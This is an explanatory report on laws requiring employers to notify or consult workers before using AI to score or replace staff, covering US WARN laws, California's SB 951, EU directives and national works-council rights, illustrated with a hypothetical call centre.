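# Advance notice and consultation before employers introduce AI that manages or replaces workers

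## What notice and consultation duties are

Notice and consultation duties are legal rules that require an employer to tell workers, or their representatives, about a change at work before it happens. Some also require the employer to discuss the change with them or get their consent. Many of these rules date from the factory closures and mass layoffs of the 1970s and 1980s. They are now relevant to artificial intelligence because employers use it to supervise staff and to do work that staff used to do.

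A hypothetical company employs 200 agents in its call centre. In January its managers decide to buy software that will answer simple calls, such as questions about a delivery date, without an agent. It will also listen to the calls that agents still take, score each one and pass the scores to supervisors, who will use them in reviews and bonuses. A pilot with 20 agents starts in April, and all agents move to the system in September. The budget assumes that a year later the software will answer enough calls for the company to dismiss 80 agents. Nobody has chosen the 80, and the managers may drop the idea if callers hate the software.

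Each part of this plan has counterparts in real firms. Co-op Legal Services, a British firm that handles wills and probate, uses an AI model to assess more than 50 aspects of every call and give managers a pass or fail score, according to bdnews24.com's *Co-op Legal Services uses AI to score every customer call* (2026). The firm says the tool supports staff and makes no decisions. *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules* (Pannini and Benassi, 2026) reports on a survey of more than 700 workers in British call centres. It found that 81.3% of agents in telecoms and finance work under constant voice recording, usually with software that analyses the mood of the conversation. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that such scores can move the variable part of an agent's pay by up to 40%. Cavalli (2026), in *Call center e IA, il primo settore che l’algoritmo svuota*,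 describes call centres as the first sector that algorithms are emptying of jobs.

The scoring function is algorithmic management, the use of software to do all or part of what managers do, such as assigning, monitoring, rating or disciplining workers. The answering function replaces workers. Scored agents keep their jobs, and any harm to them begins on the first day of the pilot. They need to know the criteria and to have someone who can correct a wrong score. Agents who lose their jobs to the software are harmed later and all at once, and they need time or money while they look for other work. A rule that helps one group may therefore do very little for the other.

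In practice, the use of AI to manage workers overlaps with its use to replace them. A researcher at McMaster University's DeGroote School of Business describes call-centre workers who were already losing jobs and now also work under close performance management. Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*, reports a Korean study that found worse conditions and more emotional labour for call-centre staff after AI was introduced. One likely reason is that software takes the easy calls and leaves people the angry and complicated ones. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026), in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table*, argue that for millions of workers, changes to the jobs they keep are a more immediate issue than the possible job losses that public debate dwells on.

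Estimates of how common algorithmic management is range from a tenth of employees to nine firms in ten, mostly because the surveys ask different people about different things. *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), by Eurofound, the EU agency that studies working conditions, draws on a 2024 survey of workers. It reports that computer programs monitor the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocate tasks to 18% and set the working hours of 10%. A survey of over 70,000 EU workers in 2024 and 2025 found about a quarter under some form of algorithmic management, according to Digital Watch's *Most EU workers now rely on digital tools and AI*. Employers give higher figures. In the Flash Eurobarometer of October 2026, a European Commission poll of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies, 42% used AI or algorithmic management and another 21% planned to, as EUbusiness' *42 per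 cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports. The 42% includes companies using any kind of AI. Of these, 36% use the tools to monitor performance, or about 15% of all firms polled, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). The highest figures come from the OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?*, a survey of more than 6,000 managers. Some 90% of managers in the United States, 79% in four European countries and 40% in Japan said their firms had at least one such tool. The OECD attributes its high totals to a broad definition, which counts programs that only log working time, even if they use no AI.

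### The ladder of duties

The mildest duty is to tell individuals. The employer would tell each agent, perhaps in a line in a staff handbook, that software records and scores calls. When the law sets how far ahead the employer must do this, it is advance notice. The agent can ask questions, complain or resign, but has no say over the system. The EU's AI Act goes little further. In *Towards a quality jobs act*, a briefing for the European Parliament, Pape notes that the Act only requires employers to inform workers before using a high-risk AI system and to ensure human oversight.

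A stronger duty is to tell workers' representatives, who may be union officials or members of a works council. A works council is a body elected by a firm's employees, with legal rights to information, consultation and sometimes more. The EU's 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees (EUR-Lex, 2015) defines information as passing on data so that representatives can learn about a subject and examine it. A line in a handbook would hardly meet that standard. The call centre's works council could ask for the list of things the software scores and the business case, including its figure of 80 jobs, and could bring in someone able to judge them.

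Consultation means that the employer must also listen and reply. The directive describes it as an exchange of views and a dialogue. According to a summary by EU-OSHA, the EU's agency for safety and health at work, the talks must aim at an agreement on some decisions within the employer's powers. They need not reach one. If the works council objects to the scoring and managers have heard and answered the objections, the company can still install the system.

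Under co-determination, the company cannot go ahead without the representatives' agreement, and arbitration settles the matter if the two sides cannot agree. German works councils have this kind of right over some monitoring technology. Such a council could refuse to accept the scores until the company stopped linking them to bonuses, but it could not use that right to veto the 80 dismissals.

Duties stronger than notice to individual workers depend on those workers having representatives. In a call centre with no union or works council, the company may have no representatives to inform or consult, so even a strong consultation law may change nothing there.

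Three kinds of law impose these duties. Layoff-notice laws, such as the US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act of 1988, require employers to announce a plant closing or large layoff a set time in advance. Consultation laws, such as the EU's 2002 directive, require employers to inform and consult workers' representatives about important changes, which can include new technology. Disclosure laws on algorithmic management require companies to tell people if software assigns, monitors or judges their work. According to the European Commission's *Future of Work in Europe*, the EU's first algorithmic transparency duties are in the Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as delivery and ride-hailing services. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. It would not cover the call centre, whose agents are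 ordinary employees.

### When each duty applies

The table places the duties on the call centre's calendar. It assumes a country that has all of them, which few do.

| Stage | What the company does | Duties that would first apply |
|---|---|---|
| Planning, January to March | Chooses a vendor and budgets for 80 fewer jobs | Informing and consulting representatives; co-determination over the scoring |
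| Pilot, April | Records and scores 20 agents | Telling those 20 agents individually |
| Rollout, September | Puts all 200 agents on the system | Telling the other 180 agents |
| Layoff, September of the next year | Dismisses 80 agents | Consulting representatives on the dismissals, then advance notice to the agents and a public authority, all before the layoff date |

The top and bottom rows are about eighteen months apart. The 80 job cuts were in the budget from January, but under a rule of about two months' notice, like the US federal one, the agents would not hear of them until July of the following year. By then the software would be running, the contract would still have time left, and the agents could influence little beyond the terms on which they leave.

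Consultation can also come too late. A works council that first sees the system after managers have signed with a vendor can discuss training and bonus rules but hardly the purchase. Pannini and Benassi found this order of events in many of the call centres they studied. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that workers who learn of a system shortly before it is installed have no real influence, and they want collective bargaining over its introduction and design. The preamble to the 2002 directive already described existing rules as dealing with change too much after the event.

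Early notice has problems too. In January the company does not know whether the software will work, and a warning that 80 jobs might go could frighten 200 people over something that never happens. Good agents may leave first, since they find other jobs most easily. Because early disclosure is uncertain and late disclosure is of little use, much of the argument over these laws is about whether the duty should begin with the idea, the budget, the contract or the first recorded call.

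### Four tests of success

A duty to give notice or to consult can succeed or fail in four separate ways.

One test is whether employers comply, meaning they send the notice or hold the talks on time and include what the law requires. Compliance is hard to measure because a count of notices shows only which employers sent one, and a researcher also needs to know which employers were required to send one but didn't.

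Whether workers fare better is a separate question, and how to measure it depends on the harm. For the 80 agents who lose their jobs, the measures would be weeks without work and pay in their next job. For the 120 who stay, they would be stress, the accuracy of the scores and the pay that depends on those scores. Eurofound found that performance monitoring is more consistently associated with poorer health and well-being than automated scheduling or task allocation is. But its survey compares people at a single point in time, so the association may arise because employers monitor people whose jobs are already strained.

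The duty can both hurt and help the firm. The call centre may lose weeks to talks, pay wages through a notice period and see people leave once they hear the news. But its agents know which calls the software will get wrong, and they may resist a system less if they helped shape it. In five of the six countries in the OECD survey, managers at firms without the tools gave resistance as their second most common reason for not using them, after expense.

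The last test is whether the public learns anything early. Governments have to plan retraining and benefits, but they have little information about AI's effect on jobs. In *The EU Needs Dedicated Capacity to Track AI's Impact on Jobs*, Goodger and Wierzbicka (2026) write that warnings are multiplying while aggregate employment data show little immediate displacement, and that AI companies hold the reliable figures on use. A notice from the call centre could give a labour ministry some of the missing information if it arrives before the jobs go and names the cause. An AI attribution is an employer's statement that AI or automation caused a given job loss, and a layoff notice need not contain one.

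Passing one of these tests does not guarantee passing the others. The call centre could comply with the law and help nobody, by telling all 200 agents on the required day that software may evaluate their calls but leaving them with no idea why a score fell. It could also break the law and leave its workers no worse off, for example by skipping the two months' notice and paying each of the 80 agents four months' wages in severance when it dismisses them. Many of them might prefer the money to the notice, but we would need data on their later jobs and earnings to know whether they were right.

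The same rule can benefit both the firm and its workers, or benefit one at the other's expense. If consultation exposes a fault in the scoring before rollout, the agents get fairer pay and the company avoids a costly repair. If a long notice period leads 30 of the 80 agents to resign early, the company saves their severance, and those agents benefit only if their new jobs are good.

Public information may not reflect any of this. A works council might see the whole business case in confidence and negotiate generous terms, while the labour ministry hears nothing until the layoff. If enough agents leave voluntarily and the company does not replace them, it can shrink from 200 agents to 120 without dismissing anyone. It then owes no layoff notice and has complied fully, but no public record connects the 80 lost jobs with the software.

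## Laws that require notice before layoffs

The 80 call-centre agents who stand to lose their jobs would look first to the layoff-notice laws. These apply whatever the employer's reason for the cuts, so a company that replaces agents with software owes the same notice as one that has lost its customers. Since 2025, a few American states have begun asking employers whether AI contributed to their layoffs, and California's legislature spent most of 2026 debating how much more to ask.

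### The federal WARN Act

The WARN Act covers private employers, including non-profits, with at least 100 full-time employees. People who have worked there for less than six months or who work under 20 hours a week do not count towards the 100, but they still have a right to notice if they lose their jobs. The Act also covers employers with 100 or more workers of any kind who together work at least 4,000 hours a week.

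Federal law requires notice for two kinds of event. One is a plant closing in which 50 or more full-time employees lose their jobs within 30 days. The other is a mass layoff at a single site. According to *SB 951* (2026), a California bill analysis by the Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, a layoff of 50 to 499 people counts only if they make up at least 33% of the site's full-time workforce, while a layoff of 500 or more always counts. The call centre plans to dismiss 80 of its 200 agents, or 40%, so it must give notice. If it dismissed 60, or 30%, federal law would not require notice.

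The employer must give notice at least 60 days before the first dismissal. The notice goes to the workers' union or, if they have none, to each affected worker, as well as to the state office that helps dismissed workers and the head of the local government. It must include the expected date, a contact at the company and whether the dismissals are permanent. The employer does not have to give a reason, so the notice need not mention that software is replacing the workers.

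An employer can give less than 60 days' notice in three situations. A company that is about to close a site may delay notice while it seeks money that could prevent the closure, if it reasonably believes that giving notice would scare off the lender. Notice may also be shorter because of a natural disaster or business circumstances that the employer could not reasonably have foreseen. In each case the employer must still give as much notice as it can and explain why it is short. The call centre could hardly claim that its 80 job cuts were unforeseeable, because its managers had put them in a budget twenty months earlier. A contractor that answers calls for a bank might have a better claim if the bank suddenly cancelled the contract and switched to a chatbot, because the federal regulations give the sudden loss of a major contract as an example of an unforeseeable event.

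No federal agency enforces the Act. Workers, unions or local governments have to sue in federal court, and the court cannot stop the layoff. It can order back pay and benefits for each day of missing notice, up to 60 days but no more than half the days the person had worked there. For a worker who earns $200 a day, giving no notice would cost the company about $8,600 in most courts, which count only working days. The federal appeals court for Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware counts calendar days, so the cost there would be $12,000. An employer that fails to notify the local government also risks a penalty of up to $500 a day, but it can avoid the penalty by paying its workers what it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff.

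A worker who sues can win at most roughly the wages they would have earned during the required notice period, without having to work for them. An employer that wants workers to leave immediately can pay them for the 60 days instead, which costs about the same as giving the required notice.

### Stricter rules in the states and the EU

Some states have mini-WARN laws that add to the federal Act. New York requires 90 days' notice and covers employers with at least 50 full-time employees in the state. Its law applies to layoffs of at least 25 full-time employees if they make up at least a third of the site's workforce, or at least 250 regardless of their share. The state's labour commissioner can investigate and order payment, so workers do not have to sue. Back pay is capped at 60 days, as under the federal Act, even though New York's notice period is a month longer.

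New Jersey also requires 90 days' notice and, since 2023, severance pay. The employer owes each dismissed worker a week's pay for every full year of service, even if it gives proper notice, and four more weeks' pay if the notice is late.

Cal-WARN, California's mini-WARN law, requires 60 days' notice, as federal law does, but covers more layoffs. It applies when a site that has employed at least 75 people in the past year, including part-timers, lays off at least 50 within 30 days, whatever share of the workforce that is. The call centre that dismissed 60 agents would not have to give notice under federal law, but it would in California. Cal-WARN also has no general exception for unforeseeable business circumstances.

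The EU's Collective Redundancies Directive (98/59/EC) requires consultation and notice to a public authority before a collective redundancy, meaning a layoff above a set size. Countries choose between two thresholds. The first is met when, over 30 days, an employer dismisses at least 10 workers at a site with more than 20 and fewer than 100, at least 10% of staff at a site with 100 to 299, or at least 30 workers at a site with 300 or more. The second is met by at least 20 dismissals over 90 days at a site of any size.

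An employer considering such a layoff must consult workers' representatives in good time and aim for an agreement. The talks must cover how to avoid or reduce the dismissals and how to soften their effects, such as by retraining people or moving them to other work. The employer must give the representatives, in writing, the reasons for the plan, the number of jobs affected, the timetable and the criteria for choosing whom to dismiss. It must also notify a public authority, and the dismissals cannot take effect until at least 30 days later. The authority is supposed to use that time to look for solutions.

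The EU's Court of Justice ruled in *Junk* (2005) that an employer may not send dismissal letters until it has finished consulting. In a 2009 case about Fujitsu Siemens, it held that the duty to consult begins once a strategic decision compels the employer to contemplate redundancies, even if it does not yet know the details. For the call centre, that moment might be the signing of the software contract, but this would be hard to prove because the managers could say they were still waiting to see whether the software worked.

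| | Federal WARN | California | New York | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest employer | 100 full-time employees | 75 employees at the site | 50 full-time employees in the state | Just over 20 workers at the site, or any size under the 90-day count |
| Smallest layoff | 50, if a third of the site | 50 | 25, if a third of the site | 10 to 30 in 30 days, by size of site, or 20 in 90 days |
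| Minimum wait | 60 days | 60 days | 90 days | 30 days after notice to the authority |
| Must the employer consult? | No | No | No | Yes, before it decides |
| Must it give the reason? | No | Only if AI or automation is a substantial cause | The state's form has an AI checkbox | Yes, in writing |

The thresholds matter most when an employer cuts jobs gradually. Suppose the call centre dismisses its 80 agents in four monthly groups of 20. Federal law counts small layoffs together over 90 days unless the employer shows that they had separate causes. Three groups total 60 agents, or 30% of the site, so the company still doesn't have to give notice. California counts only layoffs within a 30-day period, so it doesn't require notice either. In an EU country, the first group of 20 would require consultation under either way of counting.

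### How SB 951 shrank

State Senator Eloise Gómez Reyes introduced SB 951 in February 2026. She argued that employers already blamed AI for layoffs and hiring freezes, but that the state had no reliable data and so could act only after people had lost their jobs.

The version of 26 March would have created a separate California Worker Technological Displacement Act. It would have required 90 days' notice before AI or other automation eliminated 25 jobs or a quarter of the workforce, whichever was less. The notice would have had to name the AI system and its vendor and justify using the system. The bill would have covered employers of any size, including cities and schools, and counted independent contractors as workers. Employers with 100 or more workers could not have discharged anyone during the 90 days, and those with more than 100 would have had to give the affected workers the first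 chance at other openings.

Under that version, an employer that permanently stopped hiring for an occupation because of AI would also have had to report the decision, and the number of jobs it would leave unfilled, to the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), even if it laid no one off.

The state's union federation sponsored the bill. It told senators that employers had cited AI for close to 72,000 job cuts since 2023, about 55,000 of them in 2025. It pointed to Salesforce, which had laid off 4,000 customer support staff, and to the payments company Block, which was cutting about 40% of its workforce. The federation saw the bill as a first step towards local data on AI and jobs, and argued that earlier warning would give people time to retrain. The job-cut totals come from employers' announcements, so they count cuts that companies blamed on AI and can't establish how many AI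 caused. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951* (2026) cites a survey of 1,000 US hiring managers in which 59% admitted to stressing AI when they explained layoffs or hiring freezes, because it "plays better with stakeholders".

A coalition of employers that included the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. It argued that the definitions covered routine purchases such as payroll software, and that a company could owe notice even if it moved every affected worker to a new position. It also argued that naming products and vendors would reveal a company's strategy to competitors, and that a worker who committed misconduct after receiving notice could keep the job for 90 days. The coalition called the standard of causation vague and objected that any outsider could report an employer to the state's Labor Commissioner. It asked the legislature to copy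 Cal-WARN instead, by requiring 60 days' notice, covering only employers with at least 75 employees and excluding contractors.

The coalition got nearly all of the changes it wanted. CalMatters' *SB 951* (2026), which reproduces the bill's successive drafts, shows that an April change let employers discharge people for "reasonable and substantiated cause" during the notice period. In May, the notice period fell from 90 days to 60 and the threshold became 25 workers in a 30-day period. The threshold rose to 50 in June. The drafters also narrowed the causation test from layoffs caused "in whole or primarily" by automation to those caused "in whole".

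In July this last change worked against the employers. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, complained that no company could establish that AI alone had caused a layoff. It noted that New York employers had filed more than 160 mass layoff notices since the state began asking about AI, and none had blamed AI alone. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection agreed, but proposed broadening the duty to cover layoffs that AI caused "in whole or in substantial part". Reyes accepted the proposal.

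The committee also moved the layoff rules into Cal-WARN to avoid the confusion of two overlapping laws. A community college, for example, would have had to give its contractors one kind of notice and its staff another. With that move, the bill lost its limits on dismissal, workers' first claim on other openings, and its coverage of contractors in layoffs.

The hiring report stayed in the bill a little longer. RCRC's *Bill of the Week* (2026), from an association of rural counties, still opposed it on 20 August unless the legislature exempted public agencies. The Assembly amended the bill the next day, and the final text omits the report. LegiScan's *CA SB951* (2026) records a vote of 56 to 15 in the Assembly on 31 August. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 30 September. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the Chamber of Commerce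 still opposed the bill, citing compliance costs and potential penalties.

### What the signed law requires

SB 951 does not create any new occasion for notice. An employer that already owes a Cal-WARN notice must add certain facts if AI or other automation caused the event "in whole or in substantial part" by replacing or automating jobs. The signed text, which appears in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026), asks for four things:

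- the number, occupation and location of the layoffs that are substantially due to automation
- the job functions that the technology will take over
- the category or type of AI system or other technology
- the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top

The notices no longer include the vendor's name, why the company chose the tool, or whether the company offers retraining. The EDD must publish a summary of these notices and a statewide total every quarter.

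The law does not define "substantial part" or set a percentage for it. If an employer dismissed 80 agents because software now answers 40% of calls and a client has also left, it would have to judge for itself whether the software was a substantial cause. It would have some reason to decide that the software was not, because a notice headed "technology displacement" may attract reporters and union organisers. Some companies may instead cite AI as the cause because investors like to hear it. The Labor Commissioner or a court could eventually set a threshold.

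It is also unclear what penalty an employer faces for leaving the AI details out of a notice. SB 951 leaves Cal-WARN's penalties unchanged, according to *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026) by the employment law firm Littler. Those penalties, like the back pay, apply to employers that fail to give notice, and the AI details fall under a separate part of the law on what a notice contains. A judge might treat a notice without those details as no notice. If not, an employer that sends a timely notice but leaves them out might owe nothing.

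The text sets no start date, so under California's usual rule the duty should begin on 1 January 2027. By then, Newsom's review may have superseded it. Burns (2026), in *Is California reimagining WARN for the AI era?*, explains that in May 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes to Cal-WARN within 180 days to make it a better early-warning tool. The deadline fell in mid-November. The Chamber of Commerce had argued that the legislature should wait for that review.

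Unions claimed the signing of SB 951 as a victory, but the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) says only that the law gives workers more information about AI layoffs and provides for a state study of hiring. Californians who lose their jobs to software will get slightly more information, but no earlier notice. Governor Newsom had already vetoed a 90-day notice period for Cal-WARN in 2023.

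### Other measures that add AI to layoff notices

Connecticut passed a law in 2026 that adds AI to layoff notices. Legislators in New York, New Jersey and Illinois have introduced bills with the same aim. In Congress, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would amend the WARN Act, and the Fair Warning Act (H.R. 5761) is a separate bill on layoff notice. Neither has become law.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and the legislative terms in New York and Illinois end at about the same time. Sponsors would have to reintroduce any bills that have not passed by then. New Jersey's legislative term runs until January 2028. A federal amendment would matter most in states with no mini-WARN law, where an employer can lawfully send a layoff notice that gives no cause.

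### What falls outside the notice laws

If 30% of the call centre's remaining agents left each year and the company hired nobody, it would be down to 120 agents in about 17 months, slightly sooner than through its planned layoff. It would owe no notice, because the WARN Act does not treat resignation or retirement as an "employment loss", and neither Cal-WARN nor New York's law counts such departures. The EU directive is slightly broader, because once an employer has made five people redundant, it must also count other contracts that end on its initiative, which can include departures it pays people to accept.

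None of these laws cover hiring freezes. A freeze harms people who are never hired, so the company has no one to notify. The March version of SB 951 would have solved this by having companies report to the state. The signed law instead requires the EDD to write one report on AI and hiring by 1 January 2028. The report must cover at least one of four topics, including whether to require public notice of hiring freezes, so the EDD could comply by summarizing existing research. This requirement expires a year later.

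Burns warns that attrition, reduced hiring and restructuring may not trigger Cal-WARN's notice requirement even if together they displace many workers. Lawmakers could write other kinds of triggers, as Cal-WARN's call centre rule shows. A company that moves a call centre from California to another country must give notice whatever share of its workforce the move affects, but if it moves the same calls to software, it must give notice only if it dismisses 50 people within 30 days or closes the site.

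Layoff laws cover workers who keep their jobs only when their conditions change drastically. The WARN Act counts a cut of more than half in a person's hours as a loss of employment if it lasts six months. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2015 that an employer makes a worker redundant if it imposes a significant change to an essential part of the contract, such as pay, for reasons unrelated to that worker. Software that scores all of a worker's calls does not change their hours or, at first, their basic pay. California's SB 947, a companion law, addresses part of this gap by barring employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss people.

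## Laws that require notice or consultation before a system is introduced

Under the layoff laws, the call centre's agents would get notice about a year after the software started monitoring their calls. Other laws apply earlier, either while managers are still choosing the software or shortly before it scores its first call. The older of these laws cover any new technology and give rights to works councils and unions. Most of the newer ones cover only software that evaluates people, and they give rights to those individuals.

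### The EU's general consultation rule

The EU's 2002 directive on informing and consulting employees (2002/14/EC) lets each country choose whether to cover companies with at least 50 employees or workplaces with at least 20. The call centre is large enough under either rule. The employer only has to inform workers' representatives about the firm's economic prospects, but it must also consult them on how employment is likely to develop, especially if jobs are at risk. Consultation must aim for an agreement only if a decision is likely to substantially change the organisation of work or employment contracts.

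The call centre would have to discuss its budget for 80 fewer jobs with the works council, because it concerns the development of employment. Scoring every agent's calls would probably count as a substantial change in the organisation of work. The works council could meet managers senior enough to discuss the plan, give an opinion and get a reasoned reply.

The directive sets no deadline in days. The employer only has to inform representatives early enough for them to prepare. Managers may withhold information whose disclosure would seriously harm the business, and may share the rest in confidence. The works council could therefore know about the 80 job cuts for months without being allowed to tell the agents.

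The directive also leaves penalties to each country. Under the European Commission's 1998 proposal, if an employer seriously breached the duty, its decision would have had no legal effect on workers' contracts until it had consulted. National governments removed that clause, so a works council's power to delay a project depends on national law.

### France and Germany

In France, a company with at least 50 employees must consult its social and economic committee, the French form of works council, before it introduces new technology. The Labour Code also requires consultation before a company decides to use any technique for monitoring staff. The committee has one month to give its opinion, or two if it appoints an expert. The employer pays 80% of the expert's fee and the committee pays the rest. If the committee gives no opinion in time, the law treats it as having given a negative one, and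 the consultation ends.

The company can go ahead even if the committee's opinion is negative. If it starts before the consultation has ended, the committee can ask a judge to suspend the project. A court in Nanterre ordered such a suspension in 2025 for AI tools that the employer described as a pilot. Obstructing the committee's work is also an offence, with a fine of up to €7,500 for an individual and €37,500 for a company. The employer must also tell each employee about any evaluation method before using it.

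German works councils have more power over monitoring technology than over other technology. Section 87(1) no. 6 of the Works Constitution Act gives them co-determination over technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to any device capable of monitoring, whatever the employer intends, so it covers most workplace software that logs what people do. A conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair settles disputes, and the employer pays for it. Until the board has decided, the works council can get a court order to stop the employer from using the system.

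Section 90 of Germany's Works Constitution Act applies even if the technology does not monitor anyone. The employer must inform the works council in good time about plans for new equipment and working methods, and discuss them with the council early enough for its objections to influence the plans. Since June 2021 the section has mentioned AI by name. The works council cannot veto these plans, but an employer that fails to inform it risks a fine of up to €10,000.

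The 2021 reform also changed section 80(3), on experts. A works council normally has to show that it needs an expert, and employers often dispute this. The Act now treats an expert as necessary when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI. The two sides must still agree on who the expert is, what the expert will do and the fee. If they cannot, the works council has to go to court, which can use up much of the time the reform was supposed to save.

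German workers have these rights only if they have elected a works council. Any workplace with at least five permanent employees may elect one, but fewer than half of private-sector employees work somewhere that has done so.

### European works councils

A national works council has little influence if a head office abroad has already chosen the software. European works councils are meant to deal with this. A company must set one up if it has at least 1,000 employees in the participating countries and at least 150 in each of two of them, and if enough of them ask for it. The call centre is too small, but if it belonged to a group that planned to use the same scoring system in Dublin and Lisbon, the group's European works council would have a claim to consultation.

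Management and councils have often disagreed about which matters are transnational. A company that cuts jobs in one country can argue that the cuts concern only that country. Directive (EU) 2025/2450, adopted in November 2025, revises the 2009 rules so that the law presumes a matter to be transnational if management can reasonably expect its plan to affect workers in more than one member state. A measure in a single country also counts if its consequences are likely to reach workers in another, as when software in Dublin takes over calls that agents in Lisbon now answer.

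The revised directive also requires management to consult early enough for the council to give an opinion before the decision, and to give a reasoned written reply before deciding. Management must justify any demand for secrecy or decision to withhold information.

Each country must set financial penalties large enough to deter breaches. In 2023 the European Parliament asked for fines linked to a company's worldwide turnover and for a right to have decisions suspended. The final directive does not include the right to suspension, so a multinational willing to pay the penalty can still go ahead. Countries must pass laws to implement the directive by January 2028 and apply them a year later.

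### Canada's 120 days

Canada has had a law specifically on advance notice of new technology since the early 1970s. It followed a 1965 inquiry into a railway's plan to run its trains without stopping through towns where crews had always changed. Better locomotives had made the stops unnecessary, and the collective agreement, while in force, gave the workers no say over the change.

Under the Canada Labour Code, an employer must give the union at least 120 days' notice of a technological change that is likely to affect the conditions or job security of a significant number of the workers covered by a collective agreement. The Code defines such a change as the introduction of new kinds of equipment or material, together with a related change in how the employer does its work. The notice must describe the change and give its date, the approximate number and type of employees affected, and the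 likely effects on them.

The union then has 30 days to ask the Canada Industrial Relations Board for permission to reopen bargaining, even if the collective agreement has years left to run. If the union asks, the employer cannot make the change until the Board refuses, the two sides agree, or bargaining reaches the point where a strike would be legal. If the employer gives no notice, the Board can stop the change for up to 120 days, order the employer to take back displaced workers, and make it pay for their losses.

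This rule would force the call centre to change its timetable. If managers choose the software in mid-January and notify the union the same day, they cannot start using it until mid-May, a month and a half after the planned pilot. They might argue that a pilot with 20 agents does not affect a significant number of workers, but the rollout would.

The rule applies only to unionised workers whose employers are under federal labour law. These employers, such as banks, airlines, railways and telephone companies, employ only a small share of Canadian workers. An employer and union can replace the rule if their collective agreement has its own terms for helping workers adjust. A bank's unionised call centre could be covered, but an independent call centre would normally come under provincial law. Some provinces have similar rules.

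### European laws aimed at software

The Platform Work Directive sets the most detailed disclosure duties on algorithmic management, and they apply whether or not the people who work through a platform are its employees. A platform must tell each worker which of their actions it monitors, which kinds of decision its software makes or supports, and the main factors behind those decisions and their relative importance. It must also explain the grounds on which it can suspend an account or refuse payment. Workers must get this information by their first working day and again before any change that affects their working conditions.

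The platform must also consult the representatives of its employed workers before it introduces such systems or changes them substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country pays for the expert if the cost is proportionate. The directive also bars platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional or psychological state, and it allows only a human to decide to suspend or dismiss someone.

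Only four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) wrote the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. About ten others had finished consulting employers and unions or had published work plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into law. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted three countries with the directive in national law, not including Lithuania, and found that eight, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft. Unions fear that some countries will use the new law to weaken existing protections, according to Stawiska (2026), *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

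A directive generally does not bind private companies until a country makes it national law, so a delivery rider in Berlin cannot yet use it to make an app explain why it offers fewer shifts. The EU's Court of Justice can fine countries for such delays, and Simet and Bacciarelli note that it fined Germany €34 million in 2025 over a whistle-blower directive. Regulators already have some powers, and in August 2026 Dutch authorities fined Uber €825 million for dismissing drivers through automated systems.

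The International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, adopted a convention on platform work on 12 June 2026. It binds only countries that ratify it. It contains rules on automated systems, although Privacy International's *What will the new Convention on Decent Work in the Platform Economy* (2026) criticises some of the convention's wording as vague.

The EU's AI Act covers ordinary employers as well as platforms. Article 26(7) requires employers to notify affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include those that monitor and evaluate workers' performance, so call-scoring software would normally qualify. The notice need only state that workers will be subject to the system. The employer does not have to explain the system's criteria or wait a set number of days before using it.

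This duty was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 along with most other rules for high-risk systems. The Act exempts systems already on the market before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A company could therefore buy an existing scoring product in 2027 and not have to give notice under Article 26(7) until the vendor redesigned it. The ban on AI that infers workers' emotions has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The Commission's guidelines list tracking call centre employees' anger by voice as an example of a prohibited use, but allow call centres to analyse customers' moods.

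The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already applies to nearly all of these systems. An employer that collects personal data must tell each person why and on what legal basis it does so, who will see the data and how long it will keep them. If it makes an important decision about someone solely by automated means, it must also give meaningful information about the logic involved. This extra duty does not apply if a supervisor genuinely weighs each score the system produces. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exception in a 2023 case about credit scores, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the person who acts on it relies on it heavily.

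For risky data processing, the GDPR requires an impact assessment, and the employer must ask workers or their representatives for their views "where appropriate", which leaves much to the employer's discretion. Aloisi and De Stefano also point out that a system can comply with data protection rules and still set unreasonable targets or impose bad schedules. The rules cover how the employer uses data, not whether a target such as 40 calls a shift is too high.

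Spain has extended a right of this kind to workplaces generally. Since 2021, employers have had to tell works councils about the parameters and rules of algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or dismissal. The right covers any such algorithm, whether or not it counts as high-risk AI, but it does not let works councils veto them.

### American states

The United States has no federal law that requires employers to tell workers about algorithmic management. Some cities and states have begun to write narrower laws. New York City's Local Law 144, for instance, covers only tools for hiring and promotion.

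California came close to a general rule. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 7* (2025), known as the No Robo Bosses Act, would have required written notice at least 30 days before an employer first used an automated system for decisions about pay, schedules, tasks, performance or discipline. The notice would have listed:

- the kinds of decision that the system could affect
- the data it would use and where they came from
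- any factors known to have a disproportionate effect on its output
- who had created it
- any quotas it measured, and what could happen to workers who missed them

The bill would also have required employers to keep an updated list of their systems, and it covered independent contractors. Governor Newsom vetoed it in October 2025. In his veto message, quoted by National Law Review, he objected to "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools".

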